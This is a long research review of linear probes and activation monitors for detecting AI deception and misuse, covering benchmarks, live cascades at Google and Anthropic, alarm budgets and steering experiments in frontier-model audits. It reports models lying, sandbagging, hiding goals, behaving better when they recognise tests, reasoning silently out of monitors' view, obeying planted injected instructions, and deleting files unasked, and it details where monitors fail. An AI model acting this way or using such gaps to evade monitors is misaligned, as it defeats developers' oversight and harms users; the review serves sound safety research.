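Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained an influential early probe on very simple data. They placed each factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be honest and again after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, then trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the method ignores the last five tokens of each statement. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the…" isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

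The tests were much less artificial. In one, a model acting as a trading bot can trade on an inside tip, against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. Another involved sandbagging on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the probe on datasets like these.

The original study also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of all its tokens, but the code set the cut-off from individual token scores pooled across replies. When they set the cut-off from the reply averages instead, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

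### Four models in Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers, all written by the four models under test. Two of its seven datasets come from model organisms. The other five include ones on insider trading, lies told on instruction and lies in response to hazardous questions.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared the benchmark's own probe, which also learns from honest and deceptive instructions, with a direction that needs no labelled lies. They computed this direction by having each model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters and taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. The table gives the mean AUROC over each model's datasets, excluding the model organisms.

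| Model | Benchmark's probe | Role-play direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.682 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.530 | 0.441 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.570 | 0.762 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.527 | 0.900 |

The benchmark's probe performs close to chance in three of the four models, but much of this is due to the choice of layer. The probe uses layer 20, while the role-play direction comes from the middle of the network. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the middle layer, it averaged 0.778 in Llama and about 0.78 in Gemma.

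In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 in Llama raised its AUROC on this dataset from 0.109 to 0.936. However, flagging every denial of knowledge gives 0.916 without using any activations, because 125 of the 139 lies are such denials. The layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. This is compatible with a high AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks lies above honest answers within the dataset, because the cut-off was chosen on other data.

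Al Zami and colleagues then removed wording as a cue. In Llama and Mistral, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which is true after some questions and a lie after others. They rebuilt similar sets for Qwen and Gemma. They also built a "knowledge direction" by putting the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. The last column of the next table shows the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

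| Model | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Random directions can score as high as the 0.721 in Llama, so that score doesn't show even modest success. The lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so a direction that happens to reflect the topic also separates them. The same difference may help the knowledge direction, so its lead in three models doesn't prove that it tracks the model's knowledge. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies and could easily change.

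Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors with a separate cut-off for each dataset, set to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. Even with these tailored cut-offs, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on average in any model.

### Why probes miss new kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the training facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. What a probe detects apparently depends mostly on how the researchers asked the model to deceive.

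The percentages depend on how much each factor varied, so their exact values deserve limited weight. The analysis used Gemma probes from only three layers and scored them on only three datasets. The jump from 0.109 to 0.936 in Llama shows that the layer can matter a great deal on other data.

Natarajan and colleagues next wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested them on ten datasets. The original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset gave 0.797. On one part of MASK, a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each pair using results on the same dataset, and the best of 23 pairs will score well partly by luck. But probes trained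 directly on a dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was present in the activations and the generic instructions had led the probe to detect something else.

Yoo and Skapars found much the same in the role-play probe they trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They used PCA to split the training activations into components and retrained the probe on a few at a time. When they chose the components using labelled examples from the new dataset, about 14 or 15 were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Retraining on the components that the original probe relied on most did not help.

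A monitor meant for unfamiliar kinds of deception won't have those labelled examples, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples at the two ends of each component, describe the difference, and rate how well that difference should carry over to other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Sandbagging may have too little in common with lying in character for any choice of components based on role-play data to work well.

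Another remedy is broader training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of settings, nearly all with enough evidence to show whether the final reply is false. They trained larger probes on these transcripts, including some that read several layers and many tokens at once, and tested them on eight models with hidden goals. In these tests, the text of a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie, because a model without the hidden goal could honestly say the same thing.

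Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had earlier tested a probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.91 when prompts told the base models to lie, but 0.75 on model organisms built from the same base models. The new probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. The earlier failure therefore seems to be due more to narrow training data and small probes than to a missing signal.

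Two details make the success less impressive. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed and honest denials where the reasoning revealed no lie, which excluded unclear cases. They also tested a much simpler method, in which they asked the model after its denial whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so in these models reading activations may add little beyond asking.

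Probes transfer across prompts, but unreliably. A high AUROC on one kind of lie is weak evidence that a probe will detect another kind, particularly when the examples can be told apart by their wording. Broad training data looks like the best remedy so far, though it still leaves gaps such as the mathematics model.

### Transfer across model families

The instruction-pair method works in many models when researchers train a new probe for each one. Cooney and colleagues tested it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model could answer and prompts that told it to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, had a median of 0.84. It tended to be higher in more capable models. The prompted lies may include role-play that the model doesn't represent internally as lying. The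 study's model organisms were all versions of Qwen, so it did not test trained lying in other families.

Al Zami and colleagues' role-play method worked less widely, since it failed in Qwen2.5-72B for reasons that remain unknown. One suspected cause was poor role-play. A judge model rated only 28% of Qwen's performances as fully in character, compared with 68% to 96% for the other three models. New prompts raised Qwen's share to 69%, but the resulting direction still did worse on Qwen's lies than ordinary probes trained on a single dataset.

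*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested the bolder claim that a probe trained on one model family can detect deception in another, using three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). It used relative representations, which here are lists of cosine similarities to 48 anchor prompts. With 24 facts, the mean AUROC across the six ordered pairs of different models was 0.933.

All the lies in that test followed a prompt that opened a game of fiction, and the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the game could have scored just as well. Nyoma therefore trained probes on this format and tested them on a bluffing game in another model family, and vice versa. The mean AUROC was still 0.821, which makes the prompt format a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, because both formats present the lie as a game.

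Prompt length is another possible confound. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the longer lie prompts, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. A score near zero means that the probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so it may have been reacting to the filler. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved.

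There is good evidence that the same training procedure works across families for prompted lies, but the evidence for a shared deception representation is thin. It comes from three models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the result clearly held for only one of the three pairs of families after controlling for length.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception under steering

Most deception probes are trained on models following instructions to deceive, but the worry is about models that deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared both kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, and a user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

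Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. When probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, the best AUROC was 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find the more obvious traces of instructed deception. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

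Luikham then computed a direction from each setting and steered with it. The next table shows a judge model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how deceptive the replies were when the prompt contained an incentive but no instruction.

| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed direction subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Instructed direction added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous direction subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |
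| Spontaneous direction added | 45.9 | 87.8 |

The instructed direction clearly has an effect outside the setting it came from. Because spontaneous fabrication was rare, Luikham also separately analysed the replies that were fabricated without steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Six random directions averaged 35%, so most of the effect depends on which direction is used, though a fair part does not.

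It is unclear whether the two kinds of deception share one mechanism. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission when taken from activations during the reply. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. A probe for spontaneous deception also barely worked there, with an AUROC of 0.604. Luikham measured these cosines at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may be closer. If they are not, then two nearly perpendicular directions both affect deception, as happens with refusal.

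Other studies also find that the direction that best detects deception is often poor at steering it. Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 27 scenarios, each with an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the role-play direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and two random directions did not have this effect. The direction from a standard instruction-trained probe lowered the score by only 0.09, which could be chance. The steered replies also sounded like the deceptive characters, so the edit may have changed the model's speaking style and hidden the fact as a by-product.

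Results on AI agents are similar. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that the directions that best detected an agent's false reports did not reduce them. In 110 reports from one model, Muse, a separate honesty direction cut the share of lies to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction. However, it preserved only 80% of reports, compared with 96%, which may account for part of the drop. The benefit also disappeared when the agent continued its task under steering. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), which used a single model family, steering raised the rate of honest outcomes above its 50% baseline. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid outcomes.

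Nyoma's steering test in *Rift* was entirely negative. Adding the deception direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B produced nonsense, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". This at first looked like lying about all eight test facts, because the correct word had vanished from every answer. No answer at any setting contained a plausible falsehood, and subtracting the direction from lies never restored the truth. Zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%, and no control showed that the procedure could steer anything. Nyoma concludes that the direction which detects lies across families can't produce them. But the probe that worked across families took lists of cosine similarities as input, while the steering vector was an ordinary difference in means within one model, so the experiment didn't test the same direction for both detection and steering.

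Only one of these studies steered models from several families. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, one on correct answers (the honest copy) and one on plausible wrong answers (the dishonest copy). Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.9997). They did nearly as well (0.99 to 1.00) on two copies whose training data had nothing to do with honesty, because any fine-tuning leaves a trace. On paraphrased questions, the direction between the honest and dishonest copies scored only 0.52 to 0.59.

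Steering the honest copies along this direction had no clear effect in any family. In Llama, wrong answers rose from 53% to 80% when Zolfaghari added the direction and to 78% when Zolfaghari subtracted it, and many replies were strings of repeated tokens, which is consistent with general damage to the model. The choice of layer may also have hurt the experiment. Zolfaghari edited four of the five models at layer 1, 2 or 3, where the probe first reached its maximum, but an accurate probe at a layer doesn't show that steering will work there. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion and doesn't claim that these models lie, since they may simply have learned wrong answers.

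These studies therefore show causal control over deceptive replies only within single models, most convincingly in Llama-3.1-70B, and not across model families. Even in that model, the evidence shows only that steering changed how often replies were false or left something out. To show that it changed an intention to deceive, researchers would have to solve the labelling problem for the steered replies too.

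## Activation monitors in live systems

Researchers have mostly tested deception probes on saved transcripts. Google and Anthropic have run similar probes on live traffic to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. These monitors can work even if steering doesn't, but they must separate harmful from harmless conversations in unlabelled traffic with few enough false alarms to be practical.

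### From activations to an alarm

A typical monitor works in five steps:

1. As the model processes each token, the monitor copies the activation at one or more layers.
2. A probe turns each activation into a score, such as w·h + b.
3. The monitor pools the token scores into one score for the conversation so far, for example by averaging them.
4. It compares the pooled score with a cut-off.
5. It passes doubtful cases to a slower and costlier model that reads the text.

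The first four steps add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with a width of 4,096 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

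A monitor with a second stage that uses more compute is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses two cut-offs, t₁ and t₂. The monitor lets a prompt through if its score is at most t₁, flags it if the score is at least t₂, and sends anything in between to a language model to classify.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful. Even if the monitor catches all of them, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

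Suppose the developer raises the cut-off until the false positive rate is 0.01%, and the monitor still catches 60 of the 100. It then produces about 100 false alarms, and 37.5% of all its alarms are real. The AUROC is the same at both cut-offs.

The monitor with the higher AUROC can be the less useful one. For example, monitor A might score half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one, but score the other half no differently from harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Monitor B scores every harmful conversation above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%, which are perhaps lessons on computer security. Its AUROC is 0.99. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, monitor A can catch 50 harmful ones without a false alarm, while monitor B raises 9,999 false alarms before it catches any.

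A cascade helps because the first stage no longer has to be right about every conversation it flags. If a second model clears 99% of the 9,999 false alarms and confirms 90 of the 100 real ones, about 190 alarms remain and nearly half are real. The second model reads only 1% of the traffic. The cascade works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the second model also flags the security lessons that set off the probe, it will clear few of the false alarms.

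### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The team trained the probes on short prompts and also tested them on long ones, most close to a million tokens, that had a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

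A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks, because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. A prompt of 200 tokens averages 2, so the monitor flags it. A prompt of a million tokens averages −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code, so the monitor misses it.

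Taking the highest token score instead solves that problem, because the harmful request now scores 5 however long the prompt is. But with a million harmless tokens, there are a million chances for one stray high score. The team selected a design that averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. A lone 5 among scores of −1 then gives only −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row still give 5. The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token within a window.

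| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
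| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the selected probe, but training it took 22 times the resources. The activations contained the information, but the simple average had diluted it.

Other changes in the prompts were harder to handle. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, or about 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts, so it would be a poor basis for blocking users directly.

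When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower combined error than the probe or Flash alone. This error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is well established, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. The gain in accuracy is less certain, since the error bars overlap and the researchers compared cascade settings on the test data.

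The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. But the study covers only the user's prompt, so it can't show how well a probe would catch a reply that turns harmful halfway through.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system monitors the reply as the model writes it, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues trained the system's probe on activations from every layer of that model.

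Training a probe to score a reply token by token is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training error towards the tokens with the highest scores. This lets the probe give the harmless opening a low score without penalty, while still heavily penalising a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

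They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one stray score could not trigger an alarm. In live use they replaced this with a running average,

averageₜ = α × scoreₜ + (1 − α) × averageₜ₋₁

which needs only one stored number per conversation. (Here α sets how quickly the average forgets old tokens.) If the average exceeds a cut-off, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines both stages, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

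Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on production traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The next table compares the system with three earlier designs. The last column counts the serious vulnerabilities that hired testers found in each.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found |
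|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One model reads every exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe cut the cost to about a fortieth of what it was in the design where one model reads everything. Refusals were slightly more common than in the previous two designs. The security gain is less clear than the cost saving. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck.

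The refusal rate is not a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the refused exchanges were harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

The testers attacked the whole system, so their results don't show how much of the protection comes from the probe. In a separate test on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe alone blocked nearly as many as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two together did clearly better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that reading activations adds information that a second text classifier would not. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the measured gain is probably slightly overstated.

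### Alarm budgets for agents

Monitoring an AI agent makes false alarms more frequent, because one task can give the monitor many chances to raise one. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets the alarm budget per task and chooses the cut-off on separate calibration tasks. Gao monitored a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark where web pages, emails and other tool results contain planted instructions. The probe read the agent's activations just after the agent received a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted against the budget if any safe attempt raised an alarm.

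The main activation monitor was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, but its rate on the test cases was 18.7% (14 of 75). It caught 20 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A comparison monitor that used only the text had a slightly higher false alarm rate, 20.0%, so the problem isn't specific to activations. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases must have differed in some way that raised the scores of harmless attempts, and a live service faces the same risk whenever its users change what they ask for.

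A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at a budget of 5% it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases.

AUROC can also understate an advantage. In another of Gao's tests, which asks whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation, adding activations to a word-based monitor raised the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised detection from 38% to 64% when the cut-off was set for a 5% budget. Gao concludes only that a good probe score doesn't establish that an alarm policy will work, not that activation monitors fail in general.

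A strict budget also needs a lot of calibration data. The strictest cut-off that m harmless cases can support is the highest score among them. The chance that more than a share α of new harmless cases would score above it is

(1 − α)ᵐ

Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires 59 independent cases for a budget of 5%, 299 for a budget of 1%, and about 6,000 for a budget of 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's system. Gao had only 23 cases in a test on browser agents and set no cut-off, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87. The formula also assumes that new traffic resembles the calibration data, which was not true on AgentDojo.

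### Capturing activations while serving users

Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations out of Qwen2.5-7B. The delay was too small to detect when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. One pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds. The measured delay does not include running the probe.

Fitting a monitor into a live system is harder than doing the monitor's arithmetic. Commercial serving software processes tokens from many users in one batch, and the batch changes at every step as requests start and finish. The monitor must match each row of activations to a user and a position in the conversation. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx that does this for vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

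In Llama-type models, vLLM saves time by postponing one of the additions to the residual stream, so the obvious place to read the stream contains only the latest MLP output. A probe trained on the residual stream would produce meaningless scores there without triggering an error message. Khatri guards against this by checking that the captured activations match those from a slower reference system.

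The operator must also decide whether the model should wait for the probe. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the reply, but it adds delay. In vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the batch, and a stopped reply still gains at least one more token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and avoids this delay, but it may flag harmful text only after the text has been sent. If the probe can't keep up, the operator has to drop data or slow the model. In one test with a deliberately slow probe, the probe processed only about half of the activations when data was dropped, and waiting for it cut the model's speed by 53%.

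Khatri measured overhead on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, running on a laptop processor, so the results are weak evidence about large services. With monitors attached, the model's speed stayed within 7% of normal, but the normal speed varied by about 5% between runs. Eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of each step's time. Steps are much shorter on the graphics processors that real services use, so the same probes would take a larger share of each one. The vLLM version is experimental, and Khatri has validated it only for models that run on a single worker process, whereas the largest models need several.

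### When the model changes

Developers often update and replace their models. Because separately trained models don't share coordinates, an old probe is useless in a newly pre-trained model. It may still work after lighter fine-tuning, but Khatri warns that probes can degrade on new versions of a model and even with new prompt templates.

The cut-off is more fragile than the probe. Suppose scores for harmless inputs follow a bell curve and the cut-off sits 3.09 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an update raises all scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the rate rises to 0.26%. The AUROC stays the same because scores for harmful and harmless inputs rise by the same amount. A developer who rechecked only the AUROC would miss that the false positive rate had more than doubled.

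The parts of a monitor therefore age differently:

| Part of the monitor | Same model, fine-tuned further | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Test, and retrain if needed | Retrain |
| Cut-off | Recalibrate on recent traffic | Recalibrate on recent traffic |
| Pooling design | Keep | Keep, but test again |
| Labelled harmful and harmless requests | Keep | Keep |
| Labelled behaviour, such as lies | Check that the labels still hold | Generate and label again |
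| Second stage that reads text | Keep | Keep, but test on the new model's replies |

Retraining a misuse probe for a new model is fairly easy, since a request for help with a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it. The developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit new weights. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their labelled exchanges for the probe and found that more did not help. Retraining a monitor for the model's own behaviour is much harder, because Gao's labels, for example, record what one Qwen agent did after reading a planted instruction, and a different agent might have done something else. A deception probe has the same problem, and its accuracy already varies widely with the kind of lie.

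A learned map could instead transfer the old probe to the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan's transported direction beat one computed from a few new labels, but they compared the two at a false positive rate of 5%, which is a hundred times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system. Nobody has shown that a transported probe stays accurate at the much stricter cut-offs needed for live traffic. For misuse monitors, where labels are plentiful, retraining is the safer choice.

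### Why developers want these monitors

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, said that monitoring is becoming more urgent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The most common way to monitor a language model is to have another one read its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this method relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

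One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model writes out no working, a monitor that reads only text has no reasoning to inspect.

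Anthropic's interpretability team is interested in activations for the same reason. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Some of these go beyond probes by translating activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team already uses such tools in production monitors but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

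AISI is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says oversight is increasingly critical because developers can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, while AISI's primer warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. OpenAI's internal system reflects the same caution. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the system's first layer, followed by a model that reviews the case, further automated investigation and finally human review.

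The Google and Anthropic results support using probes as a low-compute first filter for misuse. They give much weaker support for using probes to catch a model that reasons silently towards something its developers don't want. Developers can train misuse probes on requests that people can read and label, then use a text-reading model to check what the probes flag. They can't label or check reasoning this way when it leaves no text.

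## Interventions in safety audits of frontier models

Some developers now inspect a model's activations before releasing it and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. These audits are best read like medical case reports. They describe large commercial models in realistic situations, but each covers one model and a limited set of episodes, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

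### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model may behave better in a safety test than in real use if it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, but over 80% of its replies mentioned that the situation looked like a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding those replies would not solve the problem.

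The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early training snapshot with the final model. On the test scenarios, features for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were more active in the final model. For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase.

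They then steered away from 14 directions at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention a test less often. The effect on harmful actions depended on the direction and the scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
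|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same length on the honeypots, which reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no harmful actions. Steering in general therefore doesn't explain harmful actions at a rate of 8% or 9%, though a rate of 1% is a single reply and means little. The control is also a better comparison for the sparse autoencoder features than for the four prompt-based directions, whose lengths the researchers did not match.

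In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than steering random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. There is also weak evidence that such features matter without steering. In 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier snapshot, these features predicted harmful actions slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test.

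The steered rate of 8% or 9% is not a reliable measure of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It may be too high, because suppressing suspicion of fake content may also make a model less suspicious of a dishonest user. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic raising a similar possibility about that later model: considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. The rate could also be too low if steering removes only part of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

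Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a similar experiment with a stricter control. The researchers computed three directions from matched prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They built control directions the same way from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, while the neutral directions had smaller or non-significant effects. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. These results come from an early version of Mythos Preview, so they may not apply to the final model.

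### Emotion directions and destructive actions

In the same audit, researchers studied why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut off real internal transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

Some of the steering directions represented emotions, and others represented character traits. The researchers had computed each emotion direction from activations on stories whose characters feel that emotion. Anthropic had already found that adding such a direction while Claude read about an activity changed how much the model preferred that activity.

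Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" directions made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, "cautious", "analytical" or "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion directions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think.

The unsteered transcripts fit this account. Positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think, while negative and careful ones were less active. Each steering result is the difference between adding and subtracting a direction, so damage that occurs equally in both cases cancels out. But the researchers tried many directions and highlighted the groups with reliable effects. They don't report results for random directions in this experiment.

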